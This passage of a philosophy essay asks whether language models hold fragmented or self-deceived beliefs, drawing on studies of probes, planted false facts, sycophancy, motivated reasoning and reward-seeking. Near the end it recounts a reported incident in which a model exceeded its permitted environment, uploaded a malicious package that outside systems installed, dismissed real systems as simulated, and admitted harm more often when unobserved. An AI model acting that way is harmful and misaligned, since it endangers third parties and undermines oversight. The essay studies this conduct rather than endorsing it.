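The Wikipedia passage, the order and script of the question, and whether it asks about reality or about James can all serve as access conditions, because we can identify them before the model answers. By themselves, though, they show only that a model can use a fact in one situation and not in another. The translations and the biographies also provide integration failures, because what the model learns in one format does little to help it in the other, but they involve no contradiction.

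Incompatible answers across the 12 languages may not show a contradiction in what the model has learned. A model may name Tobias Meister in German and someone else in Hindi only because it is guessing in Hindi. If it named the same wrong person each time in Hindi, and in no other language, we would have more reason to think that it had learned something false in Hindi.

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, came closer by putting the contradiction in the prompt. They gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language, and asked about facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. When only one article contained the fact, the commercial models generally used it regardless of the question's language. When the researchers changed a name, date or number in the English article so that the two disagreed, the models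 tended to follow the article in the question's language, so the same question got different answers in English and Korean.

This case shows both an access condition and an integration failure, because both articles were in the prompt and the model did not use one to correct the other. But the model may have been following a crude rule for settling disagreements, which is to trust the source in the reader's own language, and it can apply that rule without believing either article. The conflict was also in the prompt, not in the weights. A closer parallel to Tom would be a model that had learned from German training text that the post office is on the square and from Hindi training text that it has moved. It would keep giving both answers with neither text in the prompt.

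## Do a language model's beliefs divide along stable lines?

A model that gives one answer about the post office in German and another in Hindi does not necessarily have fragments. Its answers about the post office, the bridge and the cinema might change together, as Tom's do, or each might vary separately with the wording of the question and with chance. Only the first pattern would support a fragmentation account, and only if the same groups of answers also changed together in new situations.

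In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has one answer to a question or several. They collected 100 answers to each multiple-choice question, using 20 paraphrases of it, and checked statistically whether one answer led, some answers tied for the lead, or the model was only guessing. Across nine models and four sets of questions, a single leading answer was more common than a tie.

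A model that ties between two answers, choosing A 45 percent of the time, B 45 percent and C 10 percent, may be picking at random whatever the wording. Or its answer may depend on the wording, with nine of twenty paraphrases always producing A, nine always B and two always C. Xiao and colleagues pooled the answers, so their test treats these cases alike. Wording acts as an access condition only in the second case, and even there we would need to know whether the kind of wording that produces A also goes with particular answers to other questions.

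### One estimate behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. Each case had one unknown fact: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce the higher average. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions about that fact in separate prompts. Three were about how likely the fact was, and thirteen required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

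They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes to *j*) = α_j + β_j × logit(*z*), with β_j > 0

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, *z*/(1 − *z*). The formula lets decisions differ in how much confidence they require, but a higher *z* must always make "yes" more likely. Without that restriction, one number could encode any pattern of answers, just as an access table with enough rows can fit anyone.

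Suppose a patient's *z* is 25 percent. A model that follows its instructions should screen him if told to screen anyone whose risk is at least 20 percent, but not if the threshold is 33 percent. It should also accept a bet that wins 4 points if he is ill and loses 1 if he is not, since the expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. It should decline if the bet wins only 2 points, since the expected gain is then −0.25.

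To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. In the best models, a single stated probability gave more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

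Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to how a decision was described. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that did not mention betting. They may still have had a single belief, just as a person who dislikes gambling may think rain is 60 percent likely, carry an umbrella and still refuse to bet on it.

If models' beliefs were fragmented by task, they would use one estimate when reporting a probability and another when deciding, like the cyclists who steer one way and describe steering another. Giving each case two numbers instead of one should then have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference in any of the 27 combinations of model and area.

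This is good evidence against one kind of division, but it leaves others open. Every prompt about a patient contained the same description of him, so the model could work out a similar estimate each time without having stored any belief about him. Smolin and Wilder varied the model's task but not the context. Their method also gives each case its own *z*, so it does not test whether beliefs about different things change together.

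### The model and the instance

When we say that a model believes something, we may mean the model itself or one instance of it. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, a set of weights, from an instance, which is the model together with the particular text it is processing, including any reasoning the instance has written. Thousands of instances of one model can run at the same time, each in a different conversation.

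One experiment tested how far instances differ by having two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each area without settling on a number. Each case had five separate pieces of reasoning, and each piece was then continued five times to get a probability. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. An answer also predicted other answers better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case, but predictions across different reasoning were still usually well above chance.

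Shared weights make instances similar, but what an instance writes can make it diverge from the others. Two instances that disagree are more like two doctors who trained together and then thought about a patient separately than like Sam at dinner and Sam at home, and we wouldn't call the two doctors a divided mind. An instance whose answers change during a conversation is more like Sam.

A stable boundary between a model's beliefs would have to be in the weights, because only the weights carry over to a new instance. The text of a conversation may explain a division that appears only there, but it can't fully explain why the same beliefs separate in the same way in many new conversations.

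### Answers with and without support

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question depends on what it knows about related matters. They chose 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context reduced its accuracy from 100 to 33.8 percent. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it read a discussion in which other agents agreed on Jacob Palis.

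To find out which answers would survive, they built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related ones. They scored a model's grasp of each fact as

*S* = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p_m*)^(1/*m*)

where *p* is how often it answers the main question correctly and the other terms are how often it answers each of the *m* related questions correctly. If a model is always right about Viana's office but right only 90 and 40 percent of the time on two related questions, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

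Among facts that the Qwen3 model had always answered correctly, the score predicted which answers would stay correct when other agents supplied misleading context. After one piece of such context, accuracy fell by 17.6 percent for the 35 percent of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 percent for the 35 percent with the lowest. In a version of the model trained to reason before answering, the drops were 11.3 and 22.6 percent.

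The score measures how much a model knows around a fact, not which beliefs become available together, so these neighborhoods don't yet count as fragments. Xu and colleagues' stress tests scored only the main question. They would have had to ask the related questions again after the model switched to Palis to see whether those answers had changed too.

Slow processing does not easily explain the brittle answers either. Telling ordinary models to reason before answering sometimes made them worse, although asking a model to reconsider an answer it had just given helped in nearly every case. Training also helped. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 facts it had not known, then trained it to give the same answers after reading various related and unrelated passages. When the context was misleading, the model was right 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.4 percent under the best alternative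 method. But this training rewarded the model for keeping its answer regardless of the surrounding text, so the improvement does not show that links between facts made the answers sturdier.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested each belief directly against the model's other beliefs. They give the example of a model that assigns the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris.

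They define the stability of a belief *P* as the fraction of other sentences *x* for which the probability of *P* given *x* stays above a threshold. These sentences include everything the model does not disbelieve, even sentences it neither believes nor disbelieves. To estimate these probabilities, they trained probes to classify the model's internal activity as "true," "false" or "neither" while it processed sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*."

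They did this for 12 models and three kinds of facts. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A belief's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. Next, they paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability and challenged the model three times about each. Its confidence in the less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, though, and in 24 of the 36 the margin of error included zero.

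Stability defined in this way can't show which beliefs form a group, because it averages over the sentences that might separate one group from another. Suppose six unrelated beliefs each survive 50 of 100 other sentences, so all six have a stability of 0.5. They look like a fragment if the same 50 sentences undermine all of them, but have nothing in common if a different 50 undermine each. Dies and colleagues have already estimated the separate probabilities, so they could check which is true. They would have to be careful with sentences about invented cities and medicines, which might lower the probe's estimate for any belief because the model has no opinion about them.

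Their results give one reason to doubt that they would find divisions peculiar to each model. The same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, even after allowing for how probable each belief was. This may reflect the sentences or the probes more than how any one model's beliefs are organized.

### What ten rounds of discussion change

The largest reported changes come from conversations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to help with possibly unsafe requests. They then had pairs of models argue opposite sides for up to ten rounds and asked the same questions again. GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated answers. When another model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent.

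Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position. After the debates, GPT-5 changed 40.6 percent of these choices. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40 percent of its choices but only 24.9 percent of its stated answers. In longer conversations, stated answers changed early and then leveled off, while actions kept changing. Some of these changes may have involved dilemmas so closely balanced that the model would have changed its answer anyway.

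Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its stated answers to political questions after reading long texts, and GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent. To test whether particular arguments were responsible, Geng and colleagues selected a few texts and masked the sentences closest in meaning to each question. Even with 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers after reading conservative texts. They conclude that the general outlook of a text matters more than specific information about the topic. If they are right, a fragmentation account could treat an outlook as a cue for a whole group of opinions. But some of the texts were tens of thousands of words long, so the unmasked sentences could still contain arguments that bear on a question without resembling it.

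A model may change its answer in the middle of a conversation for several reasons. It may have revised its view in response to a good argument. It may be deferring to the other speaker by giving the answer they seem to want, much as Stalnaker's listener goes along with talk of a gold tooth. Or the conversation may have activated a different fragment. We can't tell which of these happened from the percentage of answers that changed, even if it is high.

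### Going back to the first context

In a better test, researchers would ask a model six unrelated questions in context A, move the conversation to context B and ask them again, then return to A and ask a third time. Psychologists studying renewal moved animals between rooms in much the same way.

| What the researchers do | Revision | Deference | Switch of fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to B, which contains no argument and no opinion | The answers stay the same | The answers stay the same | The answers change together |
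| Add an argument in B about one of the six beliefs | Only that answer changes | That answer changes if the user seems to favor the argument | The other five answers depend on the context, not the argument |
| Return to A without giving new evidence | The revised answer remains | The answer follows what the user now seems to want | The original answers return together |

If the wording matters separately for each question, the six answers will change at different times and fit none of these columns.

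An ordinary conversation doesn't change a language model's weights, so if researchers in this test delete B and start again in A, the model should give its first answers again no matter which explanation is right. They have to go back to A while the text of B is still in the conversation. They can also copy the conversation at each stage and put their questions to the copies, which is impossible with people. The conversation that continues then contains none of the model's earlier answers, so the model can't repeat them just to be consistent.

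Some copies should get one question and others all six. If half of the copies in context A used one fragment and half used another, single questions would make every belief look random. We would see that a copy's answers belonged together only if it answered all six.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, ran a version of this test with one answer at a time. A user argued more and more insistently for a fixed wrong answer and then withdrew it. Shnaidman tested seven fairly small models on two sets of 500 questions. On the harder set, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9 percent at first, 92 percent under pressure and still 75 percent after the user asked it to ignore the pressure.

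By a strict standard, asking a model to ignore the pressure restored its original behavior in 2 of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Having the user admit to being wrong also worked in 2, asking the model to check its own answer worked in 3, and deleting the conversation worked in all 14.

If the models had only been deferring to what the user now wanted, withdrawing the claim should have reversed its effect. They behaved more like the students who remembered that the closet was empty and still blamed burning paint. A fragmentation account does not clearly predict either result, because a retraction leaves the pressure in the text and does not fully restore the first context. Shnaidman also notes that the models' own wrong answers were in the conversations and may have led them to give consistent answers later.

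Other experiments also found that earlier text continues to affect a model's responses. In *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026), models that took on one personality and then the opposite one in the same conversation expressed the second less strongly. On a questionnaire, a model that had switched to low openness scored 2.3, compared with 1.0 when low openness was its only personality. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports a similar carryover, which was strongest when models refused requests. A realistic test should therefore allow for an incomplete return to A and measure whether the beliefs that do return come back together.

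The clearest sign that beliefs move as a group comes from a model's internal representations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers to general questions. They then had Gemma 3 process a conversation, written earlier with another model, about whether the model is conscious. As the conversation went on, the probe's readings reversed for questions on that subject, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum.

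In another conversation, two models argued opposite sides of whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the readings began to swing back and forth. A set of related answers shifted while others did not, and the shift reversed even though the earlier text remained in the conversation.

This is close to what we would expect if the model had switched fragments, but the questions were all about one subject. A model playing a speaker who claims to be conscious can infer that the speaker has experiences, so its answers would change together even if it stored them separately. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role cued by the conversation. A fragment would be more plausible if the role also brought back something unrelated to consciousness that the model had learned along with that role.

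### Facts added by training

Researchers usually don't know which facts a model learned together, but they can get around this by adding the facts themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-weight model on ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 artificial documents that treated a false claim as true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The artificial documents took the form of news articles, textbooks and other kinds of writing, and surrounded each claim with supporting details.

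They then checked whether the model used the false claim in related tasks. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. For most of the 24 false claims they tried, the model applied the claim even where the connection was indirect, and it usually kept to the claim when another model argued against it. When they instead changed the weights directly to alter particular associations, the model often took on one consequence of a claim but not the rest. So a false claim can affect much of what a model does, depending on how the model learned it.

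Claims that contradicted basic science were less secure. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. This is the closest case in these studies to Tom's, because the task acts as an access condition and the conflict comes from two things the model learned in training, not from claims in the prompt.

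A simpler explanation is still possible. The second task required the model to pick out something false in the text. A model that was 80 percent confident in the inverse cube law and 99 percent confident in everything else would pick the law as the most likely mistake. To rule this out, the researchers could ask the model to bet on the law while it solves a problem and again while it criticizes the text.

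Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, deliberately built an access condition. They trained a smaller model on documents about thousands of false claims, placing a tag that stated the claim before each document. They then put new claims in the tag. The original model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag in 9 percent of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The new claims also affected the trained model's advice and estimates, though it gave them up more readily when challenged than a model trained on the claims themselves.

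Unlike Tom's mother's kitchen, the tag states the claim, so a model that sees the tag can go along with the claim without having a stored belief in it. The measure also counts an answer as belief only if the model does not say where it got the claim, so much of the improvement may come from the model no longer citing the tag.

Researchers could use these methods to build a better test. They could invent a town with two newspapers and train a model on articles in which one paper makes six unrelated claims about the town and the other contradicts all six. They would then discuss the first paper's gardening column with the model, then the second paper's, then the first's again. None of the columns would mention any of the six claims. At each stage, the researchers would ask new instances of the model about the town, without telling them which newspaper to follow.

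None of these studies has tested a model in this way. If a model's six answers changed together from one paper's version to the other's and back, the model would have two groups of beliefs with known access conditions. Researchers could then settle one of the six claims and check, as in the experiment proposed for people, whether the other five conflicts began to disappear too.

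## If a model's internal state contradicts its answer, is it self-deceived?

Asking a model about two newspapers would still show us only how it answers, so any fragment we found would rest on the behavior we wanted to explain. A probe provides more independent evidence because it measures the model's internal activity instead of its words. Sometimes the model gives one answer while the probe classifies another as true, which can make it seem that the model knows its answer is false.

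### How a probe reads "true"

To train a probe, researchers give a model many statements that they know to be true or false. For each one they record the model's activity at one layer, which is a list of several thousand numbers. They then fit a formula that turns each list into a score between 0 and 1, usually

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *h* is the list of numbers from the model, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *w*·*h* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until true statements score high and false ones score low, and leaves the model itself unchanged. When the probe later reads "true" for a new statement, this means only that the model's activity resembles its activity on the true statements used in training.

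In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether models know more than they state. They put about 1,700 factual questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They then compared how well different methods ranked right answers above wrong ones. Some methods used only the model's output, such as the probability it gave to an answer, while the probe used the model's internal activity as it processed the question and a proposed answer. On average, the probe's ranking score was 40 percent higher than that of the best output measure, though the advantage was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

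One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent, presumably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe gave "BMW" a score of 0.024 and ranked "Volvo Buses" first, with 0.465. A score below 0.5 means that the answer is more likely wrong than right, so the probe classified the model's preferred answer as false but did not quite classify the right one as true.

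Gekhman and colleagues compare such cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Lucille's case may be a closer match, because the researchers had to supply "Volvo Buses" before the probe could score it, just as someone had to say "Gretl" before Lucille could agree. This looks like another retrieval failure, and nothing suggests that the model was resisting the truth.

### Another signal that need not be a belief

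Mele replied to Gur and Sackeim that a skin response to one's own voice need not reveal a belief about whose voice it is. The same reply applies to a probe, because its score may track something that only correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that settled facts also tend to be easy to check online and widely believed by Westerners. A probe trained on such facts could detect any of these properties.

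They had already found an example in earlier work, where a probe's accuracy fell from more than 80 percent on common facts to between 40 and 60 percent once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France." Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the result depends on which layer of the model is probed. In an early layer of Llama, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked true ones above false ones almost perfectly. It ranked nearly every pair of negated sentences backward, as it would if it responded to the association between Paris and France but not to the word "not." Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of sentence.

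A probe can also track the answer that a model is supposed to give instead of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the prompt states whether a secret value is 0 or 1. Training rewarded a Gemma model for reporting the value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could have learned either. That probe ranked pairs of conversations with rivals correctly just 0.6 percent of the time. Its failure doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked every pair correctly. That perfect score shows only that the model's activity carries the true value, perhaps as a copy of the prompt.

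Probes also often fail outside the material used to train them, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews studies in which even paraphrases and typing errors made them less accurate. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, got better results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about fiction, generally worked on others, such as logic. The exception most like Sam's case was what they call sycophantic lying. They asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user who claimed to have a doctorate suggested a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth identified these lies only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

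Ying and colleagues trained a probe that worked on everything they tested, so they conclude that the earlier probes had missed a general signal. But calling a switched answer a lie assumes that the model still believed its first answer. If a mathematician's opinion had persuaded it, a probe that found no lie would have been right. Their probe, which does detect these switches, may be detecting agreement with the user.

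Slocum and colleagues ran into a similar problem with the model they had trained to believe false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. Standard probes classified most of these claims as true, in agreement with what the model said and did. But for most of the claims, the researchers also found a probe that classified the planted claim as false and ordinary truths as true. These other probes may show that some part of the model does not believe the claims, or they may instead detect that the claims came from artificial documents. We need something other than the probes' accuracy to choose between these interpretations.

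### Changing the state and watching what happens

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, each a matter of degree. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should have learned. Coherence requires it to be consistent across related sentences, so that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are not both represented as true. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work for all subjects, including cities and numbers. Use requires the representation to help determine what the model writes.

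Requiring beliefs to be coherent makes dual belief harder to find, because the more clearly a model represents both *p* and not-*p* as true, the less its representations count as beliefs. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses another definition, taken from Ward and colleagues, on which an agent believes *p* if it acts as though it observes that *p* is true and would act differently if it observed that *p* was false. Nobody can believe both *p* and not-*p* at once under that definition. A defender of fragmentation should require coherence within each access condition, as Elga and Rayo do when they put a coherent set of probabilities in each row of their table.

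Changing a model's internal state, instead of only reading it, can show whether the model uses that state. Skin responses failed this standard, since wetting people's palms would change the skin's electrical response but not whose voice they thought they heard. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. Researchers then alter the model's activity on "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe reads "false." If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was relying on what the probe reads. If it still recommends the umbrella, what the probe reads made no difference to the advice.

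Ying and colleagues tried this on a smaller Llama model by pushing its activity along the directions their probes had found. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5 percent on average, while the direction that worked for every kind lowered the odds by about 7 percent. These effects are small, but they suggest that the model did not use the best detector of truth to answer. Even a large effect might only show that the change made the model more likely to write a certain word. The evidence would be more convincing if the change also affected advice and bets that never mention the statement.

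Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that bets could reveal what a model believes, because a model can't collect its winnings. Smolin and Wilder have since found that the most capable models' bets fit the probabilities they state. We can therefore test whether a model uses an internal state by changing the state to see whether the bets change, and by changing the evidence to see whether the state and the bets change together.

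### Four ordinary reasons for the gap

Even if a probe passes these tests and reads "false" when the model answers "true," there are at least four possible explanations other than self-deception.

The first is error. Gemma may answer "BMW" only because "B58" usually goes with BMW. If it changes its answer when we tell it that the B58 is a bus, it is like Lewis correcting his map. A self-deceiver would find some reason to doubt us.

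A model's answer may also contradict its internal state because the model is playing a role. If a user asks it to speak as someone who thinks the earth is flat, it will say the earth is flat without believing it or fooling anyone. Role-play is harder to identify when nobody has asked for it. Dung and Thormann (2026) give two reasons: good role-play looks like the behavior it imitates, and theories that treat models as role-players often don't make clear predictions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that an experiment meant to change a model's belief may only start it playing a role.

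The model may also be deferring to the user. If so, its answer should change with the audience, and it should bet on the answer its internal state supports when the user has no stake in the outcome. Sam is different, at least as Mele describes him, because he would vouch for Sally even if nobody were listening.

Finally, the model may be deceiving the user. In that case, it uses the truth to choose a useful falsehood, and the resulting false belief is the user's. Researchers sometimes look for this by asking the model an easier question afterward and comparing the answers. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the later answer does not establish what the model believed when it gave the earlier one.

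A contradiction between the probe and the answer is a strange thing to look for in self-deception. If the probe shows what the model believes, the model is saying something it does not believe, which is closer to lying. The contradiction points to self-deception only if the answer also expresses a belief, in which case the model holds two contradictory beliefs. On Mele's account, a self-deceiver has only the false belief, so a good probe should agree with the model's false answer. Evidence of self-deception would then have to come from how the model formed the belief, including a motive for forming it.

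### Reasoning toward a rewarded answer

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small Llama model to write out its reasoning before answering. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that score highly. In one setting, they rewarded it for recommending a quick payoff over a larger, delayed one, then gave it new choices and a set of written principles (a "constitution") that favored waiting. The other four settings rewarded waiting, taking risks, avoiding risks, and complying with harmful requests, each with a constitution that favored the opposite.

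As training went on, the models increasingly gave the answer that training had rewarded, and found ways to read the constitution as permitting it. One model argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. Howe and Carroll take their definition of motivated reasoning from Kunda, who ran the caffeine experiment. A second model rated each piece of reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and in 46 of 50 cases its rating was within one point of a researcher's. Motivated reasoning rose in all five settings, including those that rewarded risk and those that rewarded caution, so the effect does not depend on the content of the reward.

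The prompt in the main version of the experiment encouraged this kind of reasoning, because it told the models to say which answer they thought was correct before working through the principles. When Howe and Carroll removed that instruction, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly. The judge's ratings also don't show whether a model believed it was following its principles, since a lawyer with a weak case could write the same arguments without believing them.

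Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as that an expert favored answer A, and studied cases in which the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. A probe of a model's activity before it had written a word could predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer, about as well as another model that read the full reasoning. A probe could also identify the hinted option at the start of the reasoning, hardly at all in the middle, and again near the end. The models seem to have been leaning toward an answer before they gave any argument for it. But an expert's opinion is a fair reason to change one's mind, so these models may just have been deferring to the expert without saying so.

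### A model that kept calling the internet a simulation

The case that most resembles Sam's happened by accident. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 was instructed to hack a fictional company and told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given it access. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

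Throughout, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. When real security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise, much as Sam takes Sally's evening at the theater as a sign of her innocence.

Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate instances of the model, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. The original instance had clearly treated the systems as real in only 1 percent of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the separate instances had to say whether the systems were real, while the original could leave the question unaddressed and did so 27 percent of the time. The original's instructions also gave it good reason at first to think the systems weren't real, but it kept assuming this after strong evidence that they were.

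The model's claim was false, its evidence came to favor the opposite, and something biased how it treated that evidence. It is less clear that the model believed the claim. Anthropic reran it from just before it committed to the upload, with added signs that the internet was real. The model then said 88 percent of the time, up from about 11 percent, that its target might be real, but it kept acting outside its permitted environment about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of runs. So its statements about a simulation did not keep it going. But when one added line flatly stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with the upload by that route. Perhaps, like Lynch's patient, it had some doubt all along but would stop only if it was certain the target was real.

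When Claude thought no operator would read its answer, it was also more likely to admit that it might be doing real harm. The rate rose from 13 to 27 percent. What someone believes should not depend on who is listening, so some of Claude's denials may have been meant for the audience. Anthropic first explained the incident by what Claude believed, but now says it relied too much on the model's own statements.

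Anthropic also found the kind of contradiction this section began with. In 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated. In 44 of those actions, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence, partly because the tool sometimes makes things up. Mele's reply applies here too, because the model was processing output from real websites, and its internal activity could reflect that without the model believing that the websites were real.

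In another model involved in the incidents, the written reasoning clearly did guide behavior. When Anthropic began that model's reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated, it never stopped its attack within the next ten steps. It stopped 14 percent of the time with a neutral opening, and always stopped with a statement that the internet was real. This meets the standard of use, although the researchers changed a sentence instead of an internal state. A model reads back what it has written, so a false sentence can mislead it later. The official's fake diary also misled her a year after she wrote it, but she wrote it for that purpose.

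### Is a trained habit a motive?

Mythos 5's biased reasoning that the internet was simulated may have come from a tendency to continue what it had just been doing, rather than from wanting the internet to be simulated so that it could finish its task. Anthropic found some evidence for this explanation. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Biased reasoning also did not become more common during the reinforcement learning that Anthropic examined, so rewards may not have produced it.

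Even where rewards produced biased reasoning, as in Howe and Carroll's experiment, they are not obviously a motive. People evolved a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but someone eating cake is not trying to survive. Similarly, a reward explains why a model came to recommend quick payoffs, but when the model later defends that recommendation, it receives no reward and may not be pursuing one.

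A tendency left by training could still be a motive if it works like a desire. A habit produces the same behavior whatever the result, but someone who wants something changes their behavior when they learn that getting it requires a different action. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses this difference to test whether a model is trying to please its grader, the system that scores it in training. The researchers train the model on documents that describe the grader as favoring one thing and the user another. If the model does what the user wants, it may be trying to help, and if it switches to whatever the grader is said to favor, it is seeking reward. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. This tendency is a good candidate for a motive because it responds to what the model has learned about its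 situation.

A desire to please a grader would explain why a model says certain things, but would not by itself explain why it believes them. Kunda linked motive to belief by comparing people who had the same evidence but different things to lose. Researchers could give two groups of instances the same mixed evidence about whether the internet is real, but let only one group finish the task if the internet is simulated. If only that group read the evidence as showing a simulation, and bet on that reading in private, the goal would be biasing a belief.

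Anthropic did something close to the first step. It told the second model that the model could end the task without penalty if the setup had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone down. Changing the model's incentives clearly changed its behavior. To show a bias in belief, Anthropic would also have to show that the offer changed how the model interpreted the evidence.

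### Does it take a self?

One side of the debate will say that none of this could be self-deception, because self-deception requires real desires and a single believer. Sam's belief protects him from something he dreads, but nothing in these experiments shows that the truth would be painful to a model. Intentionalists also require an intention to deceive oneself, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they use to distinguish self-deception from wishful thinking. On this view, a model with a biased belief but no such intention would at most be a wishful thinker.

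Identifying a single believer is a problem for the evidence as well as for the definition. The instances that recognized 79 percent of the evidence as real were not the instance that uploaded the package. We could attribute the recognition to the weights they share, but those weights also produced the mistake. If a doctor talks herself into a diagnosis that her former classmates would reject, their opinion is evidence that she is biased, but not that she knows better. Mele needs only evidence of bias, and he uses impartial peers to provide it. A defender of dual belief needs evidence that the doctor knows better.

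The other side will say that functional counterparts of human beliefs and desires are enough. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of a state to bring about, and argues that we have good reason to attribute both to many AI systems. Thormann (2026) similarly defines strategic deception in terms of "generalized propositional attitudes," a broader category than human beliefs and desires. Self-deception could be defined in the same way, which seems reasonable because Mele's conditions concern what a belief is, what caused it and what the evidence supports, not how anything feels.

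A definition of self-deception for models has to include a motive that biases how the model treats its evidence. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system as deceptive if its signals produce false beliefs in a receiver and lead to outcomes that serve the system's objectives, whether or not it has intentions. If we applied that definition with the model as its own receiver, an arithmetic slip that happened to serve the model's objectives could count as self-deception when the model copied it from one line of its reasoning to the next.

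On a functional view, these findings would together justify the term:

1. The model has a false belief that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and guides its choices in private, when something is at stake and no role or audience explains them.
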